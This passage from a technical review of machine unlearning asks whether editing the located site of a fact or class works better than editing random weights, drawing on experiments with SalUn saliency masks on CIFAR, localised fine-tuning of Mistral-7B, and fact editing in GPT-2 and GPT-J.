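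The two studies also measured different things. Guo and colleagues found no difference between locations on the training prompt either; differences appeared only with other formats and after retraining. Lee and colleagues measured how much of an answer the model could still reproduce, and did not test for relearning. The two repairs in the example with neurons A and B look the same on this kind of measure. If the planted region has an advantage, it is more likely to appear in a multiple-choice test, where cancelling the fact outside that region could fail.

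The goals also differed. Guo and colleagues mostly replaced one answer with another. To pass a multiple-choice test, the model then has to produce the new answer in a format it never saw during the edit, which is much harder than making an old answer disappear from its original format. A change made before the extraction step can affect every format that draws on the same information, while a change to the extraction step may affect only one.

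One experiment could combine the two designs. Researchers would plant facts in chosen vectors of the lookup layers, then unlearn them by editing either the planted vectors, other vectors in the same layers, or vectors in later layers. Testing each version with multiple-choice questions and retraining would show whether the exact vectors matter or only the layers do.

### Saliency masks in image classifiers

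Image classifiers, too, can stop giving an answer while retaining the information behind it. Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, studied SalUn, a method that makes a network forget a class of images, such as cats. SalUn computes the gradient for each weight, which measures how strongly the loss on that class depends on it, and trains only the weights with the largest gradients. In the main experiment, these were half of all the weights. Habbati and colleagues replaced this selection, called a saliency mask, with a random mask of the same size and changed nothing else.

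On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the forgotten class fell to zero whether training used the saliency mask, the random mask or no mask. The researchers then used five example images to try to recognise the class again from the network's internal vectors. This worked for 93.2% of images after training with the saliency mask, 93.9% with the random mask and 93.6% without a mask, compared with 41.5% for a network retrained from scratch without the class.

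Their statistics suit the question better than those of Lee and colleagues. They set a margin of 5 percentage points in advance and showed that the true difference between the masks very probably lies within it (p < 0.001), which is stronger evidence than failing to find a difference. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, this measure was too noisy to be conclusive, but a second measure again showed the masks to be equivalent.

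The saliency masks were also barely specific to the class. On CIFAR-10, masks for two different classes had an average overlap of 0.397, compared with 0.333 expected by chance. A class's mask overlapped almost as much (0.395) with a mask computed from the images to keep. In GPT-2, masks for different facts overlapped about as much as masks for the same facts.

Gradient-based masks concentrate on the last layers, so Habbati and colleagues also froze those layers and trained only the earlier ones, which hold about a quarter of the weights. Accuracy on the forgotten class still fell to between 0% and 4%. On CIFAR-100, however, changing the early layers left more information about the class in the network than using the saliency mask did, with 59.0% of the forgotten images still recognised in the five-image test, compared with 25.5%. Guo and colleagues found that early layers were the better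 place to intervene, so the two results together suggest no general rule in their favour. This evidence is only indirect for facts in language models, because the networks were small image classifiers and the target was a whole class.

### Locations that shift during training

*CLUE* (2025) reports that unlearning methods that first locate the relevant part of the model preserve other abilities much better than ordinary fine-tuning does. This comparison doesn't show whether the benefit comes from choosing the right weights or from changing fewer of them. Several of the same researchers later added a random control in *Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026). They located the 800 components of Mistral-7B that mattered most for a task, trained only those, and compared the result with training 800 random components with the same balance of attention and MLP parts. On tasks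 such as arithmetic, both did better than training the whole model, and the located components had no clear advantage over the random ones.

Their explanation is that the location is out of date as soon as training begins. They measured how strongly each connection in the model affected the task, before and during ordinary fine-tuning, and added up the changes. These effects changed a good deal, even for tasks the model already performed perfectly, and they changed more for attention components than for MLPs. Using the original location holds training back if the method freezes a component that the model would have come to rely on.

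This predicts that localisation should help more with factual knowledge, which depends more on MLPs, but the evidence is slight. When Chen and colleagues made the model unlearn hazardous biology by training only the located components, it got 73.6% of the hazardous questions wrong and 45.7% of a general test right. Training random components instead gave 71.6% and 44.1%. Training the whole model made it forget less (68.5%) but preserved slightly more of its general ability (46.7%).

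Part of the apparent shift may also be measurement error. For one task, rankings of the connections from two samples of the same data had a correlation of only 0.63 before any fine-tuning. Stronger support comes from an experiment in which Chen and colleagues trained the whole model, located the important components in the trained model, and then started again from the original model, training only those components. This clearly improved accuracy on arithmetic, but it requires the full training run that localisation is supposed to avoid.

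Qian and colleagues tried updating the location during unlearning. Late in the run, their method could replace up to 10% of the selected vectors. The average gains were mostly very small, and they could not have been negative, because the method kept the original selection unless a replacement gave a better final score.

A shift in where the knowledge is located is a problem for learned masks only if the masks guide further training. Deleting the selected weights changes the model in a single step, so the location can't shift partway through.

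### From usefulness back to location

Researchers often support a claim about where a fact is stored by showing that an intervention there works. Dai and colleagues, for example, suppressed and amplified their knowledge neurons and observed how the model's recall of the fact changed. Hase and colleagues object that this alone does not show whether the same change would have worked elsewhere. ROME can rewrite a fact by editing nearly any layer of GPT-J, so a successful edit is very weak evidence that the edited layer stored the fact.

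Even if unlearning works equally well somewhere else, the fact may still be in the proposed place. Lee and colleagues knew where the unwanted answers were, and unlearning still worked just as well in another region, so a model's behaviour can be changed from more than one place.

Fine-tuning can give weights a new role, so its success depends on what the weights could do as well as what they did before. In the example with two neurons, B contributed nothing to the answer, so deleting it would have left the answer intact, but fine-tuning could still make B cancel the answer. Deletion is therefore the better test of whether the original model relied on a part, and its result still holds if knowing the location doesn't improve editing or unlearning.
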